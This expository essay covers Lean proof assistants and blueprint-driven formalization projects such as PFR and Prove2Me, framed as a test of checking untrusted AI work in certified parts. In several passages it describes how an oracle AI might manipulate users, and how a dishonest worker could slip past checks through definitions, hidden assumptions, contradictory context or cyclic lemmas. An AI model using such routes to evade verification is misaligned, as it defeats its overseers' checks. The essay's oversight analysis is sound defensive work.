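# Blueprint-driven formalization projects as a best case for certified decomposition

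## Proof assistants and the idea of dividing work into checkable parts

Blueprint-driven formalization turns a large mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The organisers write a plan, called the blueprint, that splits the main theorem into many smaller statements. Volunteers or AI systems then prove these statements separately. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, verifies each proof and confirms that together they establish the theorem.

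The method also bears on the AI safety problem of how to use work from AI systems that may be more capable than people and whose honesty people cannot establish. One proposal is to accept such work only in parts that someone can check without trusting the system. Mathematics with a proof assistant is the most favourable known case for this proposal, so it is a good place to test how much the proposal can achieve.

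### What a proof assistant does

Course notes from Imperial College London compare a proof assistant to a puzzle game in which each theorem statement is a level and proving the theorem solves it. Proof assistants include Coq, Isabelle and Mizar, but the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as the most widely used. Leonardo de Moura, then at Microsoft, built Lean in 2013 to prove that programs do what they should. It is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so definitions, statements and proofs are all written as code.

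Here is a very small piece of Lean, which adapts an example from de Moura's lecture *Lean* (2026):

```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 :=
  ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. The word `Prop` marks `odd 3` as a claim, something that may be true or false. The middle line is the formal statement that 3 is odd, named `three_is_odd`. The last line is the proof. It gives 1 as the value of k and uses `decide`, a built-in procedure for simple claims, to confirm that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. Changing the 1 to a 2 produces an error, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

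A short statement can have a very long proof. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Dan Abramov's beginner's guide, *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), states it in two lines of Lean. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it, and the proof takes over 100 pages.

The part of Lean that accepts or rejects a finished proof is the kernel. People seldom write proofs in the detailed form that the kernel reads. They write tactics, short commands like `decide`, and each tactic runs a program that constructs a stretch of the detailed proof. These programs can be complicated and can have bugs. That does little harm, because the kernel goes over whatever they construct. In the words of *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a set of teaching notes, "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes."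 A user of Lean therefore has to trust the kernel, which is small, and can ignore how anyone arrived at the proof. (The kernel is a program too, and can have faults of its own.)

A new Lean proof can use, by name, any theorem already in Mathlib, the language's main community library. According to de Moura, Mathlib held more than 200,000 theorems from over 750 contributors by March 2026.

Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, the word `sorry`, which closes any goal, even 2 = 3. Using `sorry` lets one person build on a statement while someone else is still trying to prove it.

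An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof and without any promise of one. Abramov shows what a bad axiom can do. He declares as an axiom that 2 = 3, and then proves that 2 + 2 = 6: since 2 "is" 3, it is enough to show that 3 + 3 = 6, which is true. A contradiction of this kind makes every statement provable. Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, as the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns, but it does keep track of which axioms each proof relies on, directly or through other theorems. The command `#print axioms` lists them. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three:

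- two statements that imply each other are equal;
- one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty;
- when mathematicians group related objects together, the objects in a group become equal.

If a theorem's proof, or anything the proof depends on, contains a `sorry`, the list also includes `sorryAx`. Abramov found this entry when he ran the command in July 2025 on the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

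The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to distinguish whether a proof is valid from what the theorem means. Suppose the small example above had left out the "+ 1" and defined an odd number as one for which n = 2k. Then `odd 4` would have a valid proof, with k = 2, and the kernel would accept it. The mistake would be in the definition, and only a person who knows what "odd" should mean could find it. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, de Moura calls the formal statement the "trust anchor". He argues that people must read it themselves and not rely on an AI system's summary, which could introduce an error where correctness matters most.

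### Oracles and certificates

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The idea is attractive because a system that cannot act has fewer ways to do damage. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and concluded that even this narrow design "presents considerable challenges".

One difficulty is that an oracle's answers affect the world, as when someone carries out an economic plan it supplied. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that most oracles would have a motive to gain more control over the world by manipulating their users through the content of their answers, and that highly intelligent ones might be very good at it. Restricting a system to answering questions also doesn't remove its goals. It needs goals simply to decide how to think and what to find out, as Eliezer Yudkowsky,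 one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The guide also reports Bostrom's view that an oracle might be useful even if its goals differ from those of its users.

A certificate is evidence supplied with an answer that lets a simple, trusted procedure confirm it. For example, if an untrusted oracle gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, the factors are themselves a certificate, because anyone can multiply them to check the answer, whatever the oracle's motives. If the oracle is asked whether a new tax will raise employment, a bare "yes" comes with no evidence to check. A formal proof is also a certificate, and the proof assistant's kernel is the procedure that checks it.

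*Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto for controlling advanced AI through mathematical proof, builds on this property. It argues that however intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a falsehood, and people can easily check its proofs. This holds only if the axioms are consistent and the checker works, but it is still remarkable, because most ways of supervising an AI system get harder as the system becomes more capable. The Lean Language Reference already treats AI systems as untrusted sources. It sorts proofs into honest and malicious to decide how strictly to check them, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

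Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes the idea as far as it will go. In this dialogue, Alice proposes tighter and tighter restrictions on an oracle, and Bob finds a flaw in each. He objects that a system sealed in a chamber on the Moon can still influence the people who read its messages, and that even answers of only a few bits could steer events. Finally, Alice suggests that the system output only proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems that people have chosen beforehand. The proofs go to a verifier that outputs a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob admits that this might work but objects that it is useless.

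He explains that researchers in his field almost never know exactly which theorem they want, and that most of the work lies in thinking up the theorems. If the AI system may suggest theorems as well as prove them, the safety argument weakens, because choosing what to prove gives the system many ways to influence its users. Arbital's *Oracle* page summarizes the verdict by saying that it may be possible to build such a system safely, but that it is unclear how to use it to save the world.

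In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and gave the results in Lean, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow related in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). So AI systems that output checkable proofs can settle questions that mathematicians care about a great deal. This does not refute Bob, who grants in the dialogue that the box might put some fields of mathematics decades ahead. His complaint was about all the work for which nobody has yet written down the right question, whereas people had already posed the Navier–Stokes problem.

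### Dividing a project

Most valuable projects cannot be certified as a whole, because no simple procedure can confirm that a drug is good or that a policy is wise. But parts of the work may come with certificates, such as some of the calculations and software in a drug programme. Anyone who wants to use an untrusted AI system on the programme has to separate those parts out first.

Dividing the work is also necessary for a more practical reason, even where the whole project could in principle have a certificate. If a proof of several hundred pages is requested as a single task and the attempt fails, none of the work is accepted and nobody knows how much was missing. If the organisers split the proof into five hundred lemmas (small theorems used as steps towards a larger one), many workers can start at once, and each lemma the kernel accepts stays accepted.

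One example is the formalization of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University designed a blueprint for a Lean proof, and for some time software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend made slow but steady progress, completing one goal after another. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation brought 57 early-career researchers to New York for a two-week workshop. In the second week they worked on the remaining goals eight hours a day for five days, and Kontorovich then completed the last step himself. De Moura likens the mathematician in such a project to a program manager, who sets the architecture while people around the world "fill the holes".

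These people need not know or trust one another, or even understand the whole argument. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, challenged the Lean community to check it. Johan Commelin led the team that did so, and by de Moura's account its members verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Because the kernel applies the same test to every contribution, it seems that an AI system nobody trusts can contribute as safely as a volunteer who does not understand the theorem.

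Certified decomposition generalizes this arrangement. People divide a project into parts that each come with a certificate, so they can trust the whole without trusting the workers. The unverified residue is whatever the certificates do not cover and people must judge for themselves.

Even in mathematics, a proof assistant can't check everything. Someone has to judge whether the definitions and the main statement mean what they should, and whether the theorem was worth proving. The kernel can't help with the second judgment. Kontorovich, who has edited a mathematics journal, observes that Lean will readily certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Outside mathematics, the work that can't be certified may be most of the project. A team could certify every calculation in the design of a vaccine and still not know whether the calculations describe the virus.

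The size of the uncertified residue matters for safety, and so does who influences it. A dishonest worker who cannot get a false proof past the kernel can still cheat if he is allowed to write the definitions or propose how to divide the project. This is Bob's worry about suggested theorems in a more ordinary setting. A scheme that certifies nearly everything could still fail badly if the untrusted AI system also supplied the small part that nobody certified.

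### Three conditions

Mathematics seems to be a favourable case for three reasons. Each is a condition that real projects may or may not satisfy, and the way Lean works on small examples is not enough to show that they do.

**People can state the goal formally.** Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines, plus the definitions they rely on. When a goal exists only in ordinary language, a checker can confirm the parts but can't certify that together they achieve the goal. A formal statement gives less assurance than it seems to if such statements often fail to match what mathematicians meant. Unlike the missing "+ 1", a mistake in a definition that rests on fifty others is not easy to spot.

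**In Lean, certificates for the parts combine into a certificate for the whole.** The assumptions each part makes have to appear in the formal statements, and when one theorem uses another, the kernel checks that the two fit. Software tests don't ensure this. Two programs may each pass their tests and then fail when connected because their programmers made different assumptions about the data they exchange. How a large Lean project goes is still partly an empirical matter, since a lemma may turn out to be false or slightly too weak after many people have built on it, and then somebody has to repair the plan.

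**Checking a proof is much easier than finding one.** AI systems that search for proofs may make thousands of attempts, and de Moura points out that the speed of the kernel limits how much they can learn from these attempts in a given time. People also have to read the main statement and the definitions it depends on. If AI workers hand over ten thousand lines of new definitions that someone must understand to know what the theorem means, checking takes people a lot of work, however fast the kernel runs.

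## How a blueprint divides a proof: the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project

Many large Lean projects plan their work with leanblueprint, a program by the mathematician Patrick Massot. According to its documentation, PyPI's *Lean blueprints*, it dates from 2020 and the Sphere Eversion Project, which formalized a theorem about turning a sphere inside out. It became widely known in late 2023, when Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, used it to formalize a proof that he and three colleagues had just finished. The formalization took about three weeks. Participants organised it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, whose public archive records in detail who did what.

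The blueprint is a text in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language of mathematics. It reads like a very detailed paper, with a few extra commands that link each result to its Lean counterpart. Massot's program turns the text into a website and draws the dependency graph, which has a node for each definition or lemma and arrows that show which results rely on which.

### The theorem

Tao's theorem concerns F₂ⁿ, the set of all strings of n bits. Adding two strings means adding their corresponding bits without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0 and 011 + 110 = 101. If A is a set of strings, |A| is the number of strings in it, and A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A.

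For some sets, A + A is no larger than A. One example is {000, 001, 010, 011}, because the sum of any two members is already in the set. A set like this is called a subspace. Adding a fixed string such as 100 to every member gives a shifted copy, {100, 101, 110, 111}, called a coset of the subspace.

Katalin Marton conjectured that if A + A is not much larger than A, then a few cosets of a single subspace cover A. The project's home page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, gives the exact form. If A is not empty and |A + A| ≤ K|A|, then there is a subspace H, no larger than A, such that at most 2K¹² cosets of H cover A.

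The set A = {000, 001, 010, 011, 100} has five members, and A + A contains all eight three-bit strings, so K = 8/5 = 1.6. Two cosets of the subspace {000, 001, 010, 011} cover A. The theorem's bound is about 563 cosets, which is no use for so small a set. But the bound depends only on K, so it is the same for a set with billions of members and the same K.

The word "polynomial" in the name refers to this bound. An older theorem, which Tao quotes in *Marton's Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture* (2024), the abstract of a talk, allows 2 to the power K⁴ + 1, multiplied by K². For K = 10 that number has more than 3,000 digits, while 2K¹² is two trillion. (Tom Sanders had later proved a much better bound than the old one, though still not a polynomial one.)

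Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao released their proof of the conjecture on 9 November 2023. Quanta Magazine's *A-Team of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023) describes the conjecture's links to coding theory and cryptography. Plus' *Proof assistants part 2* points out that the paper was a good candidate for Lean because it was 33 pages long and relied on few outside results.

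### One lemma and its colours

The proof works with random variables instead of sets. The entropy H[X] of a random variable X measures how uncertain its value is. It is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a constant. One chapter of the blueprint, *Entropic Ruzsa calculus*, uses entropy to define the Ruzsa distance between two random variables:

d[X; Y] = H[X′ − Y′] − ½H[X′] − ½H[Y′]

Here X′ and Y′ are copies of X and Y that are independent of each other. If X and Y are both fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1 in F₂, where 1 + 1 = 0, then X′ − Y′ is also a fair coin toss, and the distance is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. If Y is always 0 instead, the distance is 1 − ½ − 0 = ½.

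A distance should never be negative, and one short lemma in the chapter proves that this one never is. Tao used the lemma as his example in a post on his own blog on 18 November 2023, *Formalizing the proof of PFR in Lean4 using Blueprint*. (PFR is short for polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa.) Slightly simplified, the blueprint entry looks like this:

```latex
\begin{lemma}[Distance nonnegative]
  \label{ruzsa-nonneg}
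  \lean{rdist_nonneg} \leanok
  \uses{ruz-dist-def}
  If X, Y are G-valued random variables, then d[X;Y] ≥ 0.
\end{lemma}
\begin{proof}
  \leanok
  \uses{ruzsa-diff}
  Immediate from Lemma 3.13.
\end{proof}
```

The first half contains the statement in ordinary mathematical English, where G is the group in which X and Y take their values. `\lean` gives the name of the matching theorem in the Lean code. `\uses` lists what the statement relies on, here only the definition of Ruzsa distance. The author writes `\leanok` to claim that the Lean version is complete. The second half does the same for the proof, which relies on Lemma 3.13, the inequality |H[X] − H[Y]| ≤ 2d[X; Y]. The left side is an absolute value, so d[X; Y] can't be negative. Someone who knows Lean can write this proof without knowing how to prove Lemma 3.13 or what Ruzsa distance is for.

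The program colours each node according to these commands. In its current version, the node for this lemma would go through the following stages:

| Appearance of the node | State of the lemma |
|---|---|
| Orange border | The blueprint needs more work before anyone can state the lemma in Lean |
| Blue border | Lean has a definition of Ruzsa distance, so someone can write the formal statement |
| Green border | The formal statement exists, with `sorry` in place of a proof |
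| Green border, blue background | The results that the proof uses are in place, so someone can write the proof |
| Green background | The lemma has a proof, but an earlier result may still lack one |
| Dark green background | The lemma and everything it relies on have proofs |

Blue was the important colour for volunteers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who was about to start his own project on Fermat's Last Theorem, took it to mean that someone could probably finish the task in one or a few sessions without reading the paper.

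Other entries contain the main argument. One defines the score τ of a pair of random variables as the distance between them plus a small multiple of their distances from the pair that the proof starts with. A second proves that some pair has the lowest possible score. A third, "tau decrement", proves that if the two variables in a pair are a positive distance apart, some other pair has a lower score. The variables in a pair with the lowest score must therefore be at distance zero, which is possible only if each is spread evenly over a coset of the same subspace, the H of the theorem. Someone proving this last step in Lean needs the statements of the second and third entries but can ignore their proofs.

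### From 15 November to 5 December

Yaël Dillies, an experienced Lean user, got the project running within 48 hours. On 15 November Tao announced in *Blueprint is starting!* (2023) that a bare blueprint was online, and spent the next days filling it with definitions and lemmas from the paper. He also added stubs to the Lean files, at first little more than a name and a description for each lemma. Massot told him that writing the blueprint and stating lemmas was the best way to attract help, but warned that some statements were bound to be slightly wrong, or not quite what later proofs needed, and that people could repair them.

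The volunteers didn't have to follow the order of the paper. Its Appendix B derives the theorem from an equivalent statement about entropy in about a page, and Tao suggested doing that part early, for practice. On 23 November Sébastien Gouëzel claimed the task of proving the final theorem, although most of the lemmas it relied on had no formal proofs yet.

Tao handed out work through numbered lists. The one he posted on 22 November, in *New version of "outstanding tasks"* (2023), had 22 entries, most with a remark on how hard the task looked or what it depended on. People claimed a task by replying. Floris van Doorn claimed one at 21:35 and reported it done at 22:53. Shreyas Srinivas, who called himself probably the most novice person there, claimed another but gave it back less than two hours later because it was past his bedtime, and Gouëzel proved it instead.

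Sometimes a task turned out to be larger than its description. Tao had described one as a straightforward combination of inequalities, but Kyle Miller found that it also needed an identity between two quantities. Miller proved the rest, and Tao added the identity to the list as a new task. Tao also split one step into six small claims that he thought might suit beginners. The volunteers worked so quickly that he had to hurry to keep the blueprint, the task list and the stubs up to date, and for a while he did no coding.

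Tao called this separation of tasks "decoupling". People who understood the whole argument could write the blueprint without knowing much Lean, and Lean experts could improve the code without knowing the field. Some contributors were computer scientists, and some just enjoyed puzzles. One hobbyist, known on the forum only as llllvvuu, had found no way to engage with mathematics since college until discovering Lean. On 2 December llllvvuu finished an algebraic lemma for a consequence of the theorem that computer scientists use. Tao credits llllvvuu with the proof in *Outstanding tasks, version 5.0* (2023).

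A server also rebuilt the whole project whenever someone proposed a change. Rémy Degenne, who wrote much of the code on entropy, considered this essential. Without it, a contributor could alter one file and not realise that the change had broken ten others.

The graph was less reliable as a measure of progress. On 20 November Johan Commelin asked whether the project was about half done, as the graph's colours suggested. Dillies replied that the early part had disproportionately many nodes because every small lemma about entropy had its own. Tao thought that many later results would be fairly easy, since their proofs mostly combined those lemmas. He was roughly right. On the morning of 5 December he announced in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (2023) that Lean had accepted the theorem with no `sorry` left.

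### Where the effort went

Tao estimated that he wrote only about 5% of the code. To his surprise, he spent most of his time organising the blueprint and coordinating contributors. He found this encouraging because it suggested that mathematicians could lead such projects without being expert Lean programmers. Commelin replied that a famous team and a famous conjecture had attracted a lot of help, and that it was still unclear what credit people would get for formalizing someone else's proof.

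The parts of the proof that mathematicians would find most interesting were fairly easy to formalize, while the steps that a paper calls obvious were slow. In the final days the group struggled with basic properties of independent random variables. Degenne had contributed more than 5,000 lines and thought that none of them concerned the main part of the paper. They all dealt with facts about entropy recalled in an appendix. An estimate based on the paper's main ideas would have missed most of this work.

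The project found only very minor typos in the paper but more mistakes in the blueprint. Some statements left out standard technical conditions, and some listed dependencies were wrong. None of these mistakes was hard to fix, and none could have led Lean to accept a false theorem, because its kernel checks the formal proofs, not the blueprint.

Van Doorn was impressed that an outsider could take a single lemma from the blueprint and formalize it without knowing the context. Massot argued that vague mathematical understanding slows a project more than technical trouble with Lean does, and that a detailed blueprint is valuable because it supplies the missing understanding. Tao came to think of the blueprint as a kind of programming language that people, rather than computers, translate into Lean.

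The volunteers could work without knowing the whole argument because Tao, who coauthored the proof, had worked through it in detail for them. A certified decomposition project that hands its lemmas to untrusted AI systems still needs someone to write the plan. A bad plan can't make a false theorem pass the check, but it can waste a great deal of work.

Three weeks was also unusually fast. Massot pointed out that at least 2,000 mathematics papers had appeared online in the same period, and that only someone like Tao or Peter Scholze could propose a project and immediately have fifteen people working on it. Two other projects, sphere eversion and a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, did not attract contributors as quickly and took much longer. The subject also made the project faster. Buzzard described this kind of combinatorics as "flying relatively close to the axioms", whereas a new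 paper in number theory may rely on thousands of pages of earlier work.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The main forerunner was the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which Commelin's team checked the very intricate proof that Scholze doubted. Scholze and Dustin Clausen had been rebuilding parts of analysis on more algebraic foundations, and much of this work relied on the theorem being proved. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, contrasts Scholze with Tom Hales, who formalized his proof of the Kepler conjecture to convince others rather than himself.

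Commelin's team used a blueprint, but by Buzzard's account there were no task lists like Tao's, and people mostly talked among themselves about what to do next. The experiment took about a year and a half and ended in July 2022. By the middle of 2021 the team had verified the part that worried Scholze most, and he wrote that the work had taught him why his proof succeeded. To formalize one step, the team had to develop a good deal of convex geometry, and Scholze realised only from this work that his proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

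### Changing a finished graph

After 5 December, the PFR project entered a second stage, in which the group derived further consequences of the theorem, including a version for the integers that Thomas Bloom added to the blueprint in *Weak PFR over the integers* (2023). The group also formalized an argument by Jyun-Jie Liao that lowers the exponent from 12 to 11. Tao's *New PFR papers* (April 2024) reported that Liao had lowered it further, to 9.

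A shorter proof of a lemma can leave the rest of the project unchanged, because other proofs rely only on the lemma's statement. Improving an exponent takes more work, because it changes the statement of one lemma, then the statements that rely on it, and so on up to the final theorem. To improve the exponent from 12 to 11, Tao often copied the old code, changed a 12 to an 11 at the top and fixed the few places where Lean reported an error.

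The step from 11 to 9 needed more new mathematics, including a different score in place of τ. In *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 3.0* (2024), Tao divided the work into fifteen tasks on 2 November and expected slow, painstaking progress. Gouëzel completed all fifteen and announced the result on 18 November. He could reuse some of the old lemmas unchanged. He could copy others, adjust their statements slightly and fix the proofs that no longer worked. He expected AI to be good at this kind of adaptation.

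Buzzard described a similar change to a proof on paper. A paper of about 35 pages by Ken Ribet begins by assuming that a certain prime p is odd. Around 2000, Buzzard needed the result for p = 2, so he had to check the paper and every work it cited for places where the assumption mattered. He eventually found that the argument worked with a few adjustments. When he wrote to Ribet and to Richard Taylor, another expert, each replied that he had thought there was an obstacle, but they named different places. With a formal proof, Buzzard could have deleted the assumption and seen which steps failed, though he would still have had to repair them.

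Dividing a proof finely can also make later improvements easier. One early consequence of the theorem had a bound of 4K²². In *hom_PFR* (2023), Gouëzel improved the bound to K¹² by deriving the consequence from an intermediate lemma instead of the final theorem. The lemma, which was messier than the theorem but more precise, had come from splitting the theorem's proof into two parts of similar length.

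Changes can also undo finished work. After completing the proof for exponent 9, Gouëzel ran `#print axioms` and found `sorryAx` in the list. While reorganising some files, Dillies had left a `sorry` in a basic lemma about probability, thinking it would make an easy exercise for someone else. All the project's main theorems relied on that lemma, so for a time none of them had a complete proof, and apparently nobody noticed. Once Gouëzel found the lemma, he fixed it easily. Lean's records showed the gap throughout, but someone had to check them. A project that accepts changes from untrusted workers would have to run `#print axioms` after every change.

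The remaining part of the project, an extension to groups other than F₂ⁿ, moved much more slowly. Tao had worried in December 2023 that volunteers might not keep working on extensions. More than a year after the paper appeared, he counted 18 gaps in *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0* (2025). The extension is now complete. The project's page in Lean's package index, Reservoir's *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, lists it among six main theorems with proofs.

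### When the text and the code disagree

In Massot's format, people write the blueprint's description of the Lean code by hand, so a `\leanok` mark is only a claim that something is finished. The blueprint program can check that every Lean name in the blueprint exists in the code, but it doesn't check whether the `\leanok` marks are right or whether the `\uses` lists match the proofs.

This caused trouble during the PFR project's second week. The blueprint marked the definition of conditional independence as done, although the Lean code had no valid definition. It also marked as proved a lemma that used the definition. Other tasks could not go ahead until Tao noticed the mistake and wrote the definition.

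Zhu, Monticone and colleagues present a remedy in *LeanArchitect* (2026). Project members using their tool tag each definition or theorem in the Lean code and write the informal explanation beside it. The tool works out the dependencies from the code, much as `#print axioms` does, and checks for `sorry` to decide whether a proof is complete. It generates the LaTeX entries from this information, and Massot's program draws the graph as before.

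Zhu and colleagues converted five existing projects to the new format and found errors in their blueprints. The blueprint for a theorem about Fourier series included a lemma that the Lean code never used, because the proof relied on a related lemma instead. The blueprint for a project on Brownian motion showed a lemma as unused, although other results relied on it. The prime number theorem project adopted LeanArchitect in January 2026, after a conversion that took about a day.

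LeanArchitect can't infer a proof's dependencies before the proof exists, so people still have to enter planned dependencies by hand. They also write the English statements, and the tool doesn't check that these mean the same as the Lean code beside them.

An accurate graph can still help people notice that a formal statement is wrong. Zhu and colleagues had one AI system draft a blueprint for a version of Taylor's theorem and another try to prove the lemmas. After one revision, three lemmas remained unproved because a wrong choice of derivative for functions on an interval had made some of the statements false. The researchers corrected the statements and proved the remaining lemmas by hand.

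In the prime number theorem project, an AI system proved a wrong formal version of a problem by Paul Erdős. The kernel accepted the proof because the statement was true as written, but it wasn't what people had intended. Tao noticed the problem because the graph showed that the proof used none of the surrounding lemmas meant to help prove the statement. If the proof had used a few of them, the node would have looked normal.

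## Why proved lemmas add up to a proved theorem

Gouëzel could start early on the final theorem of the PFR project because a Lean proof can use a statement that nobody has proved yet, and the proof remains valid once someone proves that statement.

### Conditional proofs

Two more lines extend the small Lean example about odd numbers:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : odd n) : odd (n * n) := by sorry
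theorem nine_is_odd : odd (3 * 3) := odd_square 3 three_is_odd
```

The lemma `odd_square` states that the square of an odd number is odd, but its proof is still `sorry`. The theorem `nine_is_odd` applies the lemma to 3. Lean accepts the theorem immediately, although `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx` for it. Once somebody replaces the `sorry` with a proof (if n = 2k + 1, then n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1), `sorryAx` disappears from the list without any change to `nine_is_odd`.

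The proof of `nine_is_odd` is conditional. It proves one statement, the parent, assuming that other statements, its children, hold. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a proof a proof-sketch. Prove2Me is an open platform from Columbia University on which people and AI agents formalize theorems together, and much of its design is for combining conditional proofs.

Lean represents a proof of "if A, then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The proof of A can be a few lines from an expert or ten thousand lines from an AI agent.

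Suppose every lemma in a project has an accepted proof, conditional or not. We can list the lemmas so that each one comes after its children. The first lemma has no children, so its proof is complete. The second can rely only on the first, so it holds too. Each later lemma relies only on lemmas already proved, so the top-level statement holds with no remaining assumptions.

CoCo-Prover, an AI prover for software, applies this rule while work is still going on. It is designed to treat a lemma as stable only when everything the lemma relies on is stable (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*). Until then the lemma is provisional, and other proofs may use it, but the system records which ones do.

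### What can go wrong in the combination

The argument holds only if workers prove exactly the child that the parent uses. If a worker proved `odd_square` only for n greater than 3, the result would be true, but `nine_is_odd` would no longer follow, because it applies the lemma to 3. On Prove2Me, a worker submits a file containing a theorem named `solution`. The platform accepts the file only if the theorem's statement matches the target's exactly and the file contains no `sorry` or new axiom.

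A term must also have the same definition in every proof. One worker might prove `odd 4` in a file that defines odd numbers by n = 2k, while another uses the correct definition, n = 2k + 1, to prove that every odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2. Both proofs are valid, but anyone who combined them would wrongly conclude that 4 leaves remainder 1. Prove2Me therefore ties each theorem to one version of Lean and Mathlib and keeps theorems from different versions apart.

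*Choir* (Qi and Weber, 2026) describes a similar system that runs through GitHub and also supports the proof assistants Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). For Lean, Choir can use a tool called comparator, which checks a statement and everything it depends on, including the body of each definition. No such tool exists for Isabelle or Rocq, so Choir compares only the text of statements in those languages. A worker could therefore change a statement's meaning without changing its text, for example by adding a contradictory assumption to the surrounding code. The worker could then prove anything from the contradiction, and only a reviewer could notice.

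The graph must also have no cycles. Take these two lemmas:

- Lemma A: 2 = 3.
- Lemma B: 3 = 4.

If B holds, subtracting 1 from both sides gives A. If A holds, adding 1 to both sides gives B. Both conditional proofs are correct. A careless project might count a lemma as proved once all its children had accepted proofs, and so count both A and B as proved. Any claim could be counted as proved this way if it were paired with a rewording of itself. The ordering argument rules this out, because A and B would each have to come before the other.

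In an ordinary Lean project nobody can build such a cycle, because Lean processes theorems in order and forbids references to later ones, as *Proof Perplexity* (2026) explains. A platform that publishes statements before their proofs loses this protection, because A and B would both be on the site and a proof of each could import the other. Somebody therefore has to check the graph for cycles as well as check the proofs. CoCo-Prover does this by adding a helper lemma only if the graph stays free of cycles.

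Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Prove2Me compiles each proof separately, against only the statements of its children, which limits what "Proved" means on the platform. After agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had used Prove2Me to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the team therefore fetched all 29,511 theorems and recompiled them outside the platform. The recheck compared every proof with its statement, allowed each proof only the three standard axioms plus its declared children, and looked for cycles. The team then built everything as a single Lean project, where Lean enforces the order of dependencies.

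Finally, the proof may not rely on extra assumptions. Lean's record of axioms exposes a hidden `sorry`, but an assumption can also be stated openly as a hypothesis of the theorem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an example from a project in quantum complexity theory. An automated tracker found that a placeholder for a classical result had left a `sorryAx` in the project. The team removed it and then made the unproved result an explicit hypothesis, which turned the theorem into "if the classical result holds, then …". This is honest, but an axiom check can't detect it, so the team relied on other checks and on mathematical review to catch such hypotheses. Separately, a change relaxed the project's list of permitted axioms, and an audit caught it fourteen minutes later.

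On Prove2Me, a worker can't add a hypothesis to a lemma, because the statement would no longer match. This check doesn't help if the top-level statement already contains the hypothesis, which is one reason people audit a mission's main statements before work begins. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) warns of a related fault, "semantic circularity", which a badly designed statement can introduce without any cycle in the graph and which Lean also doesn't catch.

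### Huang's sensitivity theorem in three lemmas

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. Mathlib already contains a version of the theorem, as Reservoir's *Sensitivity Theorem in Lean 4* mentions, so the example is interesting for how its proof divides into lemmas.

The theorem settled a question about Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. The sensitivity of such a function is the largest number of bits in any one input that each change the output when flipped alone. Nisan and Szegedy asked whether sensitivity is polynomially related to another measure, block sensitivity, in which groups of bits flip together. The question stayed open for almost thirty years. During that time, Gotsman and Linial translated it into a question about cubes, which Huang answered.

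The vertices of the n-dimensional cube are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and two vertices are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. One can choose half of the vertices without choosing any two neighbours. On the ordinary cube, where n = 3, one such choice is 000, 011, 101 and 110. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that if one chooses just one more than half, some chosen vertex must have at least √n chosen neighbours.

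For n = 3 that means choosing five of the eight vertices. Some chosen vertex must then have at least √3 ≈ 1.73 chosen neighbours, and therefore at least two. The vertices 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110 form a path along the cube's edges, and none has more than two chosen neighbours, so two is the best possible lower bound for n = 3.

Huang's proof uses a matrix Aₙ with one row and one column for each vertex. An entry is 1 or −1 if the two vertices are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. The following rule fixes the signs, where I is the matrix with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere:

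```text
A₁ = | 0  1 |        Aₙ = | Aₙ₋₁    I    |
     | 1  0 |             |  I    −Aₙ₋₁  |
```

A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix if multiplying some non-zero vector by the matrix has the same effect as multiplying that vector by λ. The proof sketch on Prove2Me relies on three lemmas about eigenvalues.

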